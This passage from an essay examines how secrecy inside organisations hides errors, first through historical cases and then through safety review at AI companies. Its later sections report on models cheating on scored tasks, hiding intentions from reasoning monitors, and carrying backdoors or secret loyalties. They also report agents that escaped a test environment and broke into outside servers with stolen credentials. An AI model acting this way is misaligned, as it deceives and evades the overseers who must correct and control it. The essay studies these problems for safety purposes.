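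Competition would be less of a problem if everyone followed the same rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers a joint project by the United States and its allies that would concentrate the largest training runs at highly secure facilities. No member could gain on the others by skimping on security. However, the research would still be slower than it could have been, and countries outside the project would not have to slow down.

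Money is a smaller worry for companies that spend billions on chips, but dividing knowledge can still be expensive. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* cites one estimate that security can account for up to half the total cost of a classified development project. The share would probably be lower in AI, where most of the budget goes on computing, than in military projects, which have to manufacture hardware in guarded areas. But if two AI teams train the same test model because neither knows about the other, the company pays for that computing twice.

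Waiting for permission may become a bigger problem as AI agents do more of the research. If a project takes 20 days of work plus two days of waiting for access to another team's results, the wait is 9% of the total time. If agents cut the work to two days and approval still takes two, the wait is half the total. A company could let software approve routine requests, but it would then have to trust that software to enforce the divisions between teams.

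Secrecy has made hiring harder before. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme after the war, complained in 1949 that many scientists stayed away because they expected to be unable to publish. According to the same chapter, a 1970 Defense Department report found that laboratories doing highly classified work had more and more difficulty recruiting the most capable people. AI companies can pay far more than those laboratories could. They also already restrict what their researchers publish, so a new compartment takes away less freedom to publish than it would have from a university physicist in 1949.

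Rules based on nationality would be more damaging. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, estimated in its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* that fewer than two in five of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree there. If the highest levels of security required government clearances, a company could lose many of its best people or have to keep them out of its most important projects. The uranium projects that preceded the Manhattan Project excluded scientists in this way. Szilard dated the trouble from June 1940, when the government dissolved an advisory committee because it included scientists who were not long-standing American citizens. Eugene Wigner, who later led the team that designed the reactors used to make plutonium, was one of the physicists affected and stopped working on uranium for about six months.

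### Who bears the cost

Who is affected by these problems depends on which knowledge a company restricts. If it restricts only a technique that makes biological weapons easier to build, the waiting and duplicated work mainly affect the few people who study that technique. Slower progress there may be welcome. The inventors in Gross's study moved out of the sensitive fields, which hurt wartime electronics, but a similar move away from pathogen design might be beneficial.

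A secret training recipe is different, because nearly everyone at the company works on models made with it. Restricting access to it slows the engineers who reduce running costs, the researchers who test for dangerous behaviour and the people who fix ordinary bugs, although most of their work could not harm anyone. Site-wide rules such as background checks, searches at the door and bans on working from home burden an employee who designs the billing page as much as one who knows the recipe, and job candidates weigh them before they know which team they would join. A company can spare most of its staff these restrictions by putting its few dangerous projects in a separate building with their own computers, but only if the dangerous know-how is not also used in its main product.

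## Do divided organisations miss more errors?

Dividing an organisation into compartments makes errors more likely to survive. Nobody may hold both of the facts that would reveal an error, the expert who would have spotted it may be outside the project, or outsiders may have to accept an assurance they cannot check.

The formula for the chance of a leak also gives a rough chance of catching a mistake. Suppose a training recipe contains an error, and each person who reads it has a 2% chance of noticing. If 300 people can read the recipe, the chance that at least one of them notices is 99.8%. If only 60 can, it is 70%. Restricting access to make a leak less likely therefore also raises the chance that the error survives from 0.2% to 30%. Both detection rates are probably too high, because real readers are not independent. They share the same training and may assume that someone else has checked.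 If spotting the error requires a fact that only another team knows, 60 careful readers may all miss it.

### Uranium in water

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were in danger because nobody had put two facts together. Even the plant's managers did not know how the bomb worked. The plant kept mismeasuring uranium-235, so Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, asked to visit. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

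The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. But it did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium. Feynman said that in water, about a hundredth as much uranium could start a reaction that would kill people nearby with radiation. The physicists at Los Alamos knew about slow neutrons and the staff at Oak Ridge knew how they stored uranium, but recognising the danger required both facts.

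Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept in one place, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found more danger than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but not those on the other side of the same wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff only what to do, without explaining neutrons, but someone who knows only to keep boxes apart has little reason to think about the next room. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would otherwise accept no responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel let him explain everything, and the plant's engineers then began making their own calculations and redesigning the process.

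Feynman told the story decades later and liked to entertain, so he may have embellished some details. The physics is right, though, and the case shows a weakness in need-to-know, which works only if whoever controls the information can tell who needs it. The Army did not know about slow neutrons, so it could not have known that the workers needed to hear about them.

Feynman also described a group of young Army technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months and invented a quick way to correct mistakes by recalculating only the ten or so cards around an error. The explanation was not the only change, since Feynman had also replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and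 the group was running several problems at once. It is still a good example of people handling errors better once they understood their work.

### Dust on the way to Tehran

In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the hostages held at its embassy in Tehran. Eight helicopters took off from an aircraft carrier for Desert One, a refuelling site in the Iranian desert. The mission needed six to continue, but only five were still fit to fly, so the commanders called it off. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

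For the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), Admiral James Holloway and five other senior officers reviewed the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The report found that the mission's weather team had identified dust clouds as a hazard, and a table in the plan showed how often they occurred, by place and month. But secrecy rules kept the forecasters from dealing directly with the helicopter pilots. An intelligence officer passed on the weather information instead, and the pilots said nobody had warned them about the dust they met on the way. One turned back after several instruments failed in it.

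Mechanical faults disabled two other helicopters. If the one that turned back in the dust had continued, the mission would have had exactly the six it needed. In *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, a memo to the president's national security adviser, Odom argued that better communications, closer contact with the forecasters or a guide aircraft would have kept at least one helicopter from turning back. Holloway's group was less sure. It thought the pilots might not have learned of the dust even if they had met the forecasters. It also pointed out that the helicopters were running late, so six might have flown on into worse trouble.

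### Experts outside the room

In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,500 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, but Castro's forces defeated them within days. Kirkpatrick (1961), in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, drew on interviews with about 125 CIA employees. He found that the agency's own Project Review Committee never reviewed the plan, and that those running the project largely ignored the agency's senior technical advisers. He blamed this partly on managers who lacked skill and experience, so secrecy does not fully explain these failures.

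Security rules kept the head of the section that gathered intelligence on Cuba out of the project's war room, and he had no clearance for aerial photographs. In the last weeks, his section could not read the incoming cables of the paramilitary staff, who were organizing the invasion. A four-officer unit within that staff interpreted the intelligence instead. The people working day and night on the landing therefore also judged whether Cubans would rise up to support it, and concluded that Cubans would. Kirkpatrick found no intelligence evidence that Cubans in significant numbers could or would join the invaders. He thought a specialist with no stake in the invasion should have made that judgement.

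The CIA never showed the invasion plan to its officers who sent agents into Cuba. Nobody told resistance members inside Cuba when the landing would take place, and Kirkpatrick wrote that they could therefore hardly have risen up "even if there had been 100,000 of them". Yet American newspapers had been reporting on the exiles' recruitment and training for more than three months.

The planners of the Iran rescue considered asking a few experienced outsiders to review their work as it developed. They decided against it because they thought the risk of a leak outweighed what might be a minor improvement. Holloway's group, which reviewed the mission for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. It believed independent reviewers could have questioned the plan's weak points. The planners had settled on eight helicopters partly to keep the force small enough to escape notice, and the group thought a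 planner without that constraint would probably have wanted at least ten.

A company can exclude its experts in the same way. In November 2018 The Intercept published *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, about a censored search engine for China codenamed Dragonfly. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had been at Google for 14 years, was responsible for Dragonfly's privacy review. He feared the Chinese authorities could use it to identify people who searched for forbidden subjects. He said on the record that the head of Google's China operations did not think the privacy, security and legal teams should be able to question his decisions. Other sources said members of the privacy and security teams were kept out of important meetings.

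Google replied that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers, that it had not decided whether to launch, and that no product could launch without a full privacy review. Both accounts could be accurate, since Google could have consulted some engineers and still kept others out of important meetings. Google never launched Dragonfly, so nobody knows what a final review would have found.

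The Intercept reported a more revealing episode that December. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying searches that people in China typed into a website Google owned there. Google's privacy staff learned of this from leaked information in The Intercept's earlier reporting, and objected. The engineers then lost access to the data. This suggests the privacy staff would have objected sooner if they had known earlier. Safety staff at an AI company could also be unaware of work they would object to.

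According to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, such mistakes are likely to be common in secret research. Any specialist in the world can read published work, but a classified report may reach only a few readers, none with the right expertise. The chapter adds that standards may gradually slip without outside scrutiny. These arguments are plausible, but the chapter gives no count of errors in secret and open research.

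### Taking an insider's word

People who approve a secret project often have to rely on those who want it to go ahead. After the Bay of Pigs, CIA officials defended the plan by pointing out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had approved it. But the Chiefs had based much of that approval on what the CIA told them, including its assurance that many Cubans would join the invaders at once. They told an inquiry that they had heard the final version only in a spoken briefing, which kept their staff from examining it properly. They had also assumed that the exiles could escape into the hills and fight as guerrillas if the landing failed, but the CIA had moved the landing from a site near the mountains to one surrounded by swamp.

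Kirkpatrick thought leaving written plans with President Kennedy and his advisers might have prevented the last mistake before the landing. The evening before the landing, Kennedy cancelled the air strikes meant to destroy the rest of Castro's air force. The project's military chief had warned that cancelling them would be disastrous, but he was not at the meeting where two senior CIA officials turned down the chance to phone the president and object. Kennedy may never have understood how much the landing depended on controlling the air.

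The Iran rescue had the same weakness 19 years later. Holloway's group knew of no final plan written before the mission. The Joint Chiefs heard three briefings, but because of secrecy they did not have the staff who would normally have checked the details. Odom sat in on one briefing and wondered "how they could know what they pretended to know" about what was feasible. He had encouraged his superior to trust the operation, and later admitted that he had seen too little of the rehearsals to judge.

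Voters have even less chance to check. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this "missile gap", but his opponent, Vice President Richard Nixon, could not reveal it. Kennedy won very narrowly. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* suggests that the secrecy may have affected the result, though so could many other things. It also quotes the reputed main author of a 1984 directive on computer security, who defended the measure by saying, "I can't reveal the particulars of that threat, but it is expanding daily". Listeners without a clearance could not check whether this was true.

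### From need-to-know to need-to-share

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report made the most influential official case against dividing knowledge. It traced what US agencies had known about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA followed al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. In March it learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The Commission found that neither fact reached the FBI at the time. The government put the two men on a watchlist only in late August 2001, less than three weeks before they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

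When the FBI finally began looking for al-Mihdhar, an agent investigating the earlier bombing of the warship USS Cole asked to help. An FBI analyst told him he could not because of "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations. The Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules, which would have allowed him to join the search. People had come to treat the wall as stricter than it was, which is an easy mistake when sharing too much is far more likely to end a career than sharing too little.

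The 9/11 Commission criticized need-to-know rules for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and called for a culture of "need-to-share". It did not claim that sharing would have stopped the attacks, because the plotters could have adapted. It also found that some warnings had reached the right office but had no effect. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, but no manager there saw the memo before the attacks.

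The government began sharing more, and critics blamed this for later leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, a group that publishes secret documents. The State Department had made the cables available on a military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use, partly to avoid another failure like the one in 2001. It withdrew them from that network after the leak. Critics made a similar complaint about the leaks by Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira.

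The critics are right that wider access made Manning's leak possible, since few analysts in Iraq needed cables from every embassy in the world. But an analyst can benefit from searching many cables without being able to copy them all to a disc. The network did little to detect or stop bulk copying, so part of the damage came from poor monitoring rather than the sharing itself. Neither side's examples show how many attacks wider sharing has prevented or how many leaks it has caused.

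### Groups that were free to talk

In laboratory experiments known as hidden-profile studies, psychologists give each member of a group only some of the facts. The group can find the best answer only by pooling what its members know.

Suppose three managers have to decide whether to start an expensive training run. All three know the same two reasons to start. There are also three reasons to wait (a faulty batch of data, an untested change to the code and a shortage of spare chips), but each manager knows only one of these, and no two know the same one. If all five reasons matter equally, each manager sees two reasons to start and one to wait, so all three vote to start. If they had shared what they knew, they would have seen three reasons to wait and two to start.

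Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first such experiment in 1985, asking groups of students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the information was divided so that each member knew only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did. The members could discuss anything they knew, but they spent most of their time on facts they had in common.

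Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all the information. If this figure is an odds ratio, as is usual for such results, a success rate of 80% for fully informed groups would correspond to about 33% for groups with divided information. Groups also made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member had.

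The effect on an AI company's ordinary decisions is unlikely to be eightfold. The experimenters chose problems in which the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer, whereas in everyday work they often point to the right one. Every member of the comparison groups also knew every fact, which is impossible in a company of thousands even if it has no secrets. Most participants were strangers working on a short task that had no consequences for them.

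The experiments understate the problem in one respect, though. The groups that failed to pool their knowledge were free to do so, and strict compartments would have stopped even the groups that succeeded. Stasser and other colleagues later found that groups shared more of their separate knowledge when everyone knew who was the expert on what. Dr. Chen lacks that advantage at RAND's level 5, because she cannot tell whose knowledge she is missing.

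### The Challenger launch

Removing the secrecy rules would not prevent all of these errors. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a conference call with NASA that it would be too cold to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the NASA managers on the call did not mention the dispute to the officials who made the final launch decision. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

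The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that information had been lost even though no rule prohibited sharing it, which she called "structural secrecy". Specialists could not judge each other's work, each level of management shortened the reports it passed upward, and important warnings went unnoticed among thousands of pages. Over several years, engineers and managers had also come to accept damage to the seals as normal, because every shuttle with damaged seals had returned safely. Wider access to information alone would not have helped, because many people already knew about the damage and had accepted it.

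During the conference call, the engineers discussed flights on which the seals had been damaged, and these seemed to have occurred at a wide range of temperatures. Nobody compared them with the flights without damage, which would have shown the danger most clearly. The presidential commission that investigated the accident made that comparison and found that the seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Feynman, who sat on the commission, also found that some working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

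An ordinary division of labour can hide facts just as a secrecy compartment does, so some of the errors in secret projects would probably have happened without the secrecy. The CIA's air unit, for example, stayed independent of the Bay of Pigs project mainly because it wanted to, and the two had headquarters in different buildings. But Thiokol's engineers could at least telephone NASA to object to the Challenger launch, whereas a compartment might have kept them off the call.

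Openness does not guarantee that someone will find a mistake either. A 1954 study misled most researchers in the field about stomach ulcers, although all of them could read it.

### What an inquiry can find

Inquiries usually follow disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often secrecy causes one. Suppose a government runs 100 risky operations, 80 of them under strict compartments, and a tenth of each kind fail. Investigators who examine the ten failures will find strict compartments in eight, even though the compartmented operations failed no more often than the others. To learn whether compartments raise the failure rate, investigators would also have to examine the operations that succeeded, and governments seldom publish enough about those.

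Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. After the rescue mission failed, it was obvious that the pilots had needed to see the table about dust, but beforehand someone would have had to recognize its importance among the many hazards in a long plan. Holloway's group acknowledged that hindsight had shaped its criticisms, and it found secrecy the hardest subject to judge. It thought the rules had been somewhat too rigid, but that they had preserved the surprise on which the mission entirely depended. It concluded unanimously that no single decision had caused the failure. Odom thought secrecy had made most of the other major problems worse, but he also blamed rivalry between the services and confusion over who was in command.

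An inquiry's findings depend partly on what it is allowed to examine. Kirkpatrick's survey named the CIA's poor organization, staffing and direction of the project as the fundamental cause of the failure. His staff noted in CIA's *The IG's Cuban Survey and the DD/P's Analysis of the Cuban Operation* that they had no authority to examine decisions made elsewhere in the government. In *Memorandum from CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick to CIA Director McCone*, written two months after the survey, he gave three reasons that concerned the government as a whole: it had underestimated the size of the task, failed to plan for contingencies and been unwilling to commit enough resources. He did not list secrecy, although it may have helped the first two mistakes go unnoticed.

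Secrecy can also keep an organization from learning from its mistakes. According to a history published by the CIA, only a handful of senior officers were allowed to read Kirkpatrick's survey, and it angered them. The public first saw the survey in 1998, so the planners of the Iran rescue could not have learned from a published copy that the earlier project had also lacked independent review.

The record leaves out secret operations that went well, which makes compartments look worse than they are, but it also leaves out undiscovered errors and unreported near misses, which makes compartments look better. There was no accident at Oak Ridge for an inquiry to examine, and the Oak Ridge story is well known largely because Feynman enjoyed telling it.

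## Does secrecy inside AI companies weaken safety review?

Safety reviewers are supposed to catch errors that a model's developers missed, but they need enough information to do so. Secrecy has kept outside reviewers from verifying some of what AI companies tell them. There is much less evidence that secrecy caused the training mistakes companies have admitted.

### What a reviewer needs to know

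A reviewer can run a model and watch what it does, but the model might do well in a test because it was trained on that test or because it learned to hide bad behaviour. To rule out these explanations, the reviewer needs to know how the company trained the model.

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the attempt. Training then strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the scoring has a loophole, the model learns to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company found and fixed many faulty tasks before training but missed some. A reviewer who knows which faults got through can check whether the model cheats in similar ways elsewhere.

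It also matters whether training scored the model's written reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and monitoring software scans it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes reasoning that looks bad, the model may stop writing that reasoning down without changing what it does. Harmless-looking reasoning is then much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

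Good test results mean little if the training data contained the test questions. Companies also train new models on transcripts from older ones, which can pass on the older models' habits. Public descriptions of training data are usually too general to show whether it included test questions or such transcripts. OpenAI, for example, describes the data for GPT-5.4 Thinking as public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers.

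A company may also be using a stronger model internally than any that reviewers have assessed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but by April Anthropic was heavily using the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a separate risk report on that model. It also said of the model's first internal use, "We were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed".

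A pass is less reassuring if the company kept adjusting the model until it passed, and earlier test results show whether that happened.

Only some of this information would help a competitor.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Would it reveal a valuable insight? |
|---|---|
| What behaviour training rewarded | A summary would reveal little, but the tasks and scoring code would reveal a lot |
| Whether training scored the written reasoning | No |
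| How much reinforcement learning the model had | Yes |
| Whether the data included tests or older models' transcripts | Very little, unlike the full data mix or the filtering method |
| Which unreleased models the company uses | It would reveal plans and progress, but not methods |
| What earlier tests found | Mostly no, though samples of raw reasoning could help a rival train a model |

One report gives an idea of how far commercially sensitive information overlaps with the information needed for safety review. In 2025 Anthropic let METR compare the full and public versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that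 publishing these details could help competitors. But only two of the removed items affected METR's judgement, so most of the secrets in the report had little bearing on whether the model was safe. The two items were an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the differences between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.

### Taking OpenAI's word

METR relied partly on OpenAI's word when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. It sent the company an "assurance checklist" of questions that its own tests could not settle. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. It left some details of the checklist out of the published evaluation, but Lucas Sato of METR wrote that nothing it left out had affected its conclusions.

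A few months later METR used the same method for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

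METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the model had been holding back, the true figure could have been much higher. METR's main check on the assurance that it had not held back was to search its reasoning for signs of this. METR found none, but the search was only useful if a second assurance was also true, that training had not taught the model to hide such signs.

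OpenAI gave METR more access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including to the model's raw reasoning, a version without safeguards, and reports of incidents inside the company. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It could handle tasks of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. A reviewer who could not detect the cheating would not have known which figure to believe.

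Even so, METR (2026) warned readers not to treat this evaluation as robust oversight. OpenAI had to approve the published text and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI had not used this power to change METR's conclusions, and it thought companies were right to check for accidentally disclosed secrets. It was more worried about later models. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If its successors misbehave less, they may be safer, or they may have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that nobody can tell which is true from an ordinary pre-release test, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

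### Training mistakes and who found them

A company can also give a false assurance in good faith if it doesn't know what happened in its own training. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that they had accidentally given scoring systems access to models' reasoning during training.

| Models affected | Who found the mistake | Did restricted access play a part? |
|---|---|---|
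| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, with the help of METR's questions | No evidence that it did |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a tiny share of training | Anthropic | No evidence that it did |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes | Anthropic | No evidence that it did |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking and other OpenAI models | OpenAI, with an automated scan | Not in causing it, as far as anyone knows, but secrecy made the harm harder to assess |

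The Opus 4 case is the best evidence that outside questions help. While reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report, METR asked how far training might have made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The follow-up exposed a misunderstanding among Anthropic's own staff about their training methods. In its final review, METR argued that Opus 4 might be able to keep bad goals out of its written reasoning, especially if training had put pressure on that reasoning. This made METR slightly less confident in Anthropic's conclusion, but METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

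Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes the Opus 4 mistake to unclear priorities, because Anthropic had apparently not decided whether to avoid scoring the reasoning. The 8% error affected tasks in computer use, office work and some science and engineering. In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood suggests that many groups may have been building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for making sure that all of them hid the reasoning from the scoring code.

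That would be a failure of coordination, which can happen without any access rules, like the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan found at NASA. Anthropic also let its technical employees read the passages it removed from the public report on Mythos Preview, so it was not hiding those facts from most of the people who might have objected. This does not show how much of each other's work the builders of the training tasks could see at the time, but no published evidence shows that compartments caused the error.

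Redwood thinks someone could have caught the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of what the scoring code received. If 8% of episodes had the fault, there is a 99.98% chance that at least one of the 100 would have shown it. The smaller Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. To catch either error, the checker would have needed access to the samples and to know that the scoring code was not supposed to receive the reasoning.

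In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to look for it, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made the mistake too. OpenAI's staff seem to have been wrong as well, so giving Redwood everything they knew at the time might not have changed its opinion.

Secrecy mattered more once OpenAI had found the problem. OpenAI investigated, concluded that the harm was probably small, and showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings. The draft initially left out crucial information, but OpenAI added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models.

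The published evidence left out how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, because that was commercially sensitive. Redwood considered this the most important omission. The faulty scoring system had handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose that in 0.1% of those the model mentioned a wish for power and received a lower score for it, which would train it not to mention such wishes. This would happen 15 times in every million attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake), or 15,000 times if the whole training run had a billion. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood concluded that the published evidence was reassuring to readers who trusted OpenAI, but would not convince anyone who assumed that the company had selected it to look good.

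*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) lists several more disclosures from the report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company admitted that it had exposed more reasoning to scoring, trained a model directly on bad behaviour, and let unmonitored AI agents use sensitive resources.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Many accounts date from 9 October, when the company publicly defended the dismissals. But by then both sides said the dismissals had happened the week before, which puts them between 28 September and 1 October.

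The background was a security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Chan (2026) writes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and that METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang managed safety programmes.

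In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Riley's *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization. On 9 October, OpenAI added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Its public statements did not specify what each person had done or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

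Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's account that OpenAI said verbally that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood.

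Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, Balesni discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

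Wang's case seems unrelated to METR. OpenAI told Wang that the reason was access to an executive's email. Wang says the company had granted this access for recruiting and that the IT department never removed it when asked. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as Wang's own, and after accidentally opening a sensitive one, Wang told the executive within minutes. If this account is accurate, the failure was that Wang still had access to the executive's email after the need for it had ended, which need-to-know rules are meant to prevent.

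The three also denied leaking a story about new techniques that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own work. They were also rumoured to have shared a board-level memo, but they wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the two accounts could both be partly true. Korbak could have sent METR something that a rule prohibited while sincerely trying to do the job. The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could do a lot to settle it by publishing its rules for talking to outside evaluators, which it could do without revealing any technical secrets. The three asked OpenAI to set out such rules for its staff.

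The three feared that their dismissals would have a chilling effect on the remaining staff. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". This effect is plausible, because employees who are unsure whether they may share a fact with an evaluator are safer withholding it. The "wall" made FBI staff overcautious in a similar way before September 2001. But nobody has published a survey or other measure of whether OpenAI's staff now tell evaluators less, and the three have an obvious interest in how people interpret their dismissal.

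In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he was dismissed for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. He went on to call for stricter secrecy, so people can evidently want that and still want outsiders to see safety work.

The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of the outside groups that would work inside the company.

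### Do architectural secrets matter for safety?

Some safety researchers think outsiders miss little by not knowing a company's technical secrets. Buck and Anders, of Redwood, argue that no publicly known change to model architecture since OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018 matters for understanding whether models will do what people want. Most of what researchers know about the danger of models failing to do this does not depend on the details of architecture or training algorithms. If this is right, a company could keep its designs secret from nearly everyone without making its models' safety harder to judge.

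Buck and Anders allow some exceptions. Outsiders could have predicted progress better if they had known earlier how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. Training models to reason in writing, which OpenAI at first kept secret, turned out to matter a great deal for both safety and performance. Buck and Anders also want to know more about how companies train reasoning models now, because scoring only the final answer might still change how a model writes its reasoning. They think the most important information that insiders have and they lack is how companies shape a model's character and fix its bad behaviour.

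The reply to their argument is that a reviewer usually needs facts about a particular training run rather than the general design. Redwood's own reviews support this, because the facts it needed would not have been in even a complete description of the architecture. Redwood changed its judgement of OpenAI's models when it learned that a scoring system had seen the reasoning in some of the training, and it still wanted to know how much training there had been.

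Architecture could matter more if companies change it more radically. Buck and Anders limit their claim to designs broadly similar to today's transformers. A model that did most of its reasoning in internal numbers, without writing it down, would leave monitors much less to read. The dismissed researchers wrote that Korbak had been investigating why monitors had become less able to follow the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models. If a secret design was part of the cause, reviewers would need to know about that design, or at least its effect on monitoring.

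### Tampering by a small group

Secrecy could also hide deliberate tampering. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish attacks that make a model perform worse from attacks that make it serve the attacker. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until it sees a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful, like writing insecure code. A model with a secret loyalty would look for ways to advance the attacker's interests without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable enough for sophisticated secret loyalties, but future ones may be.

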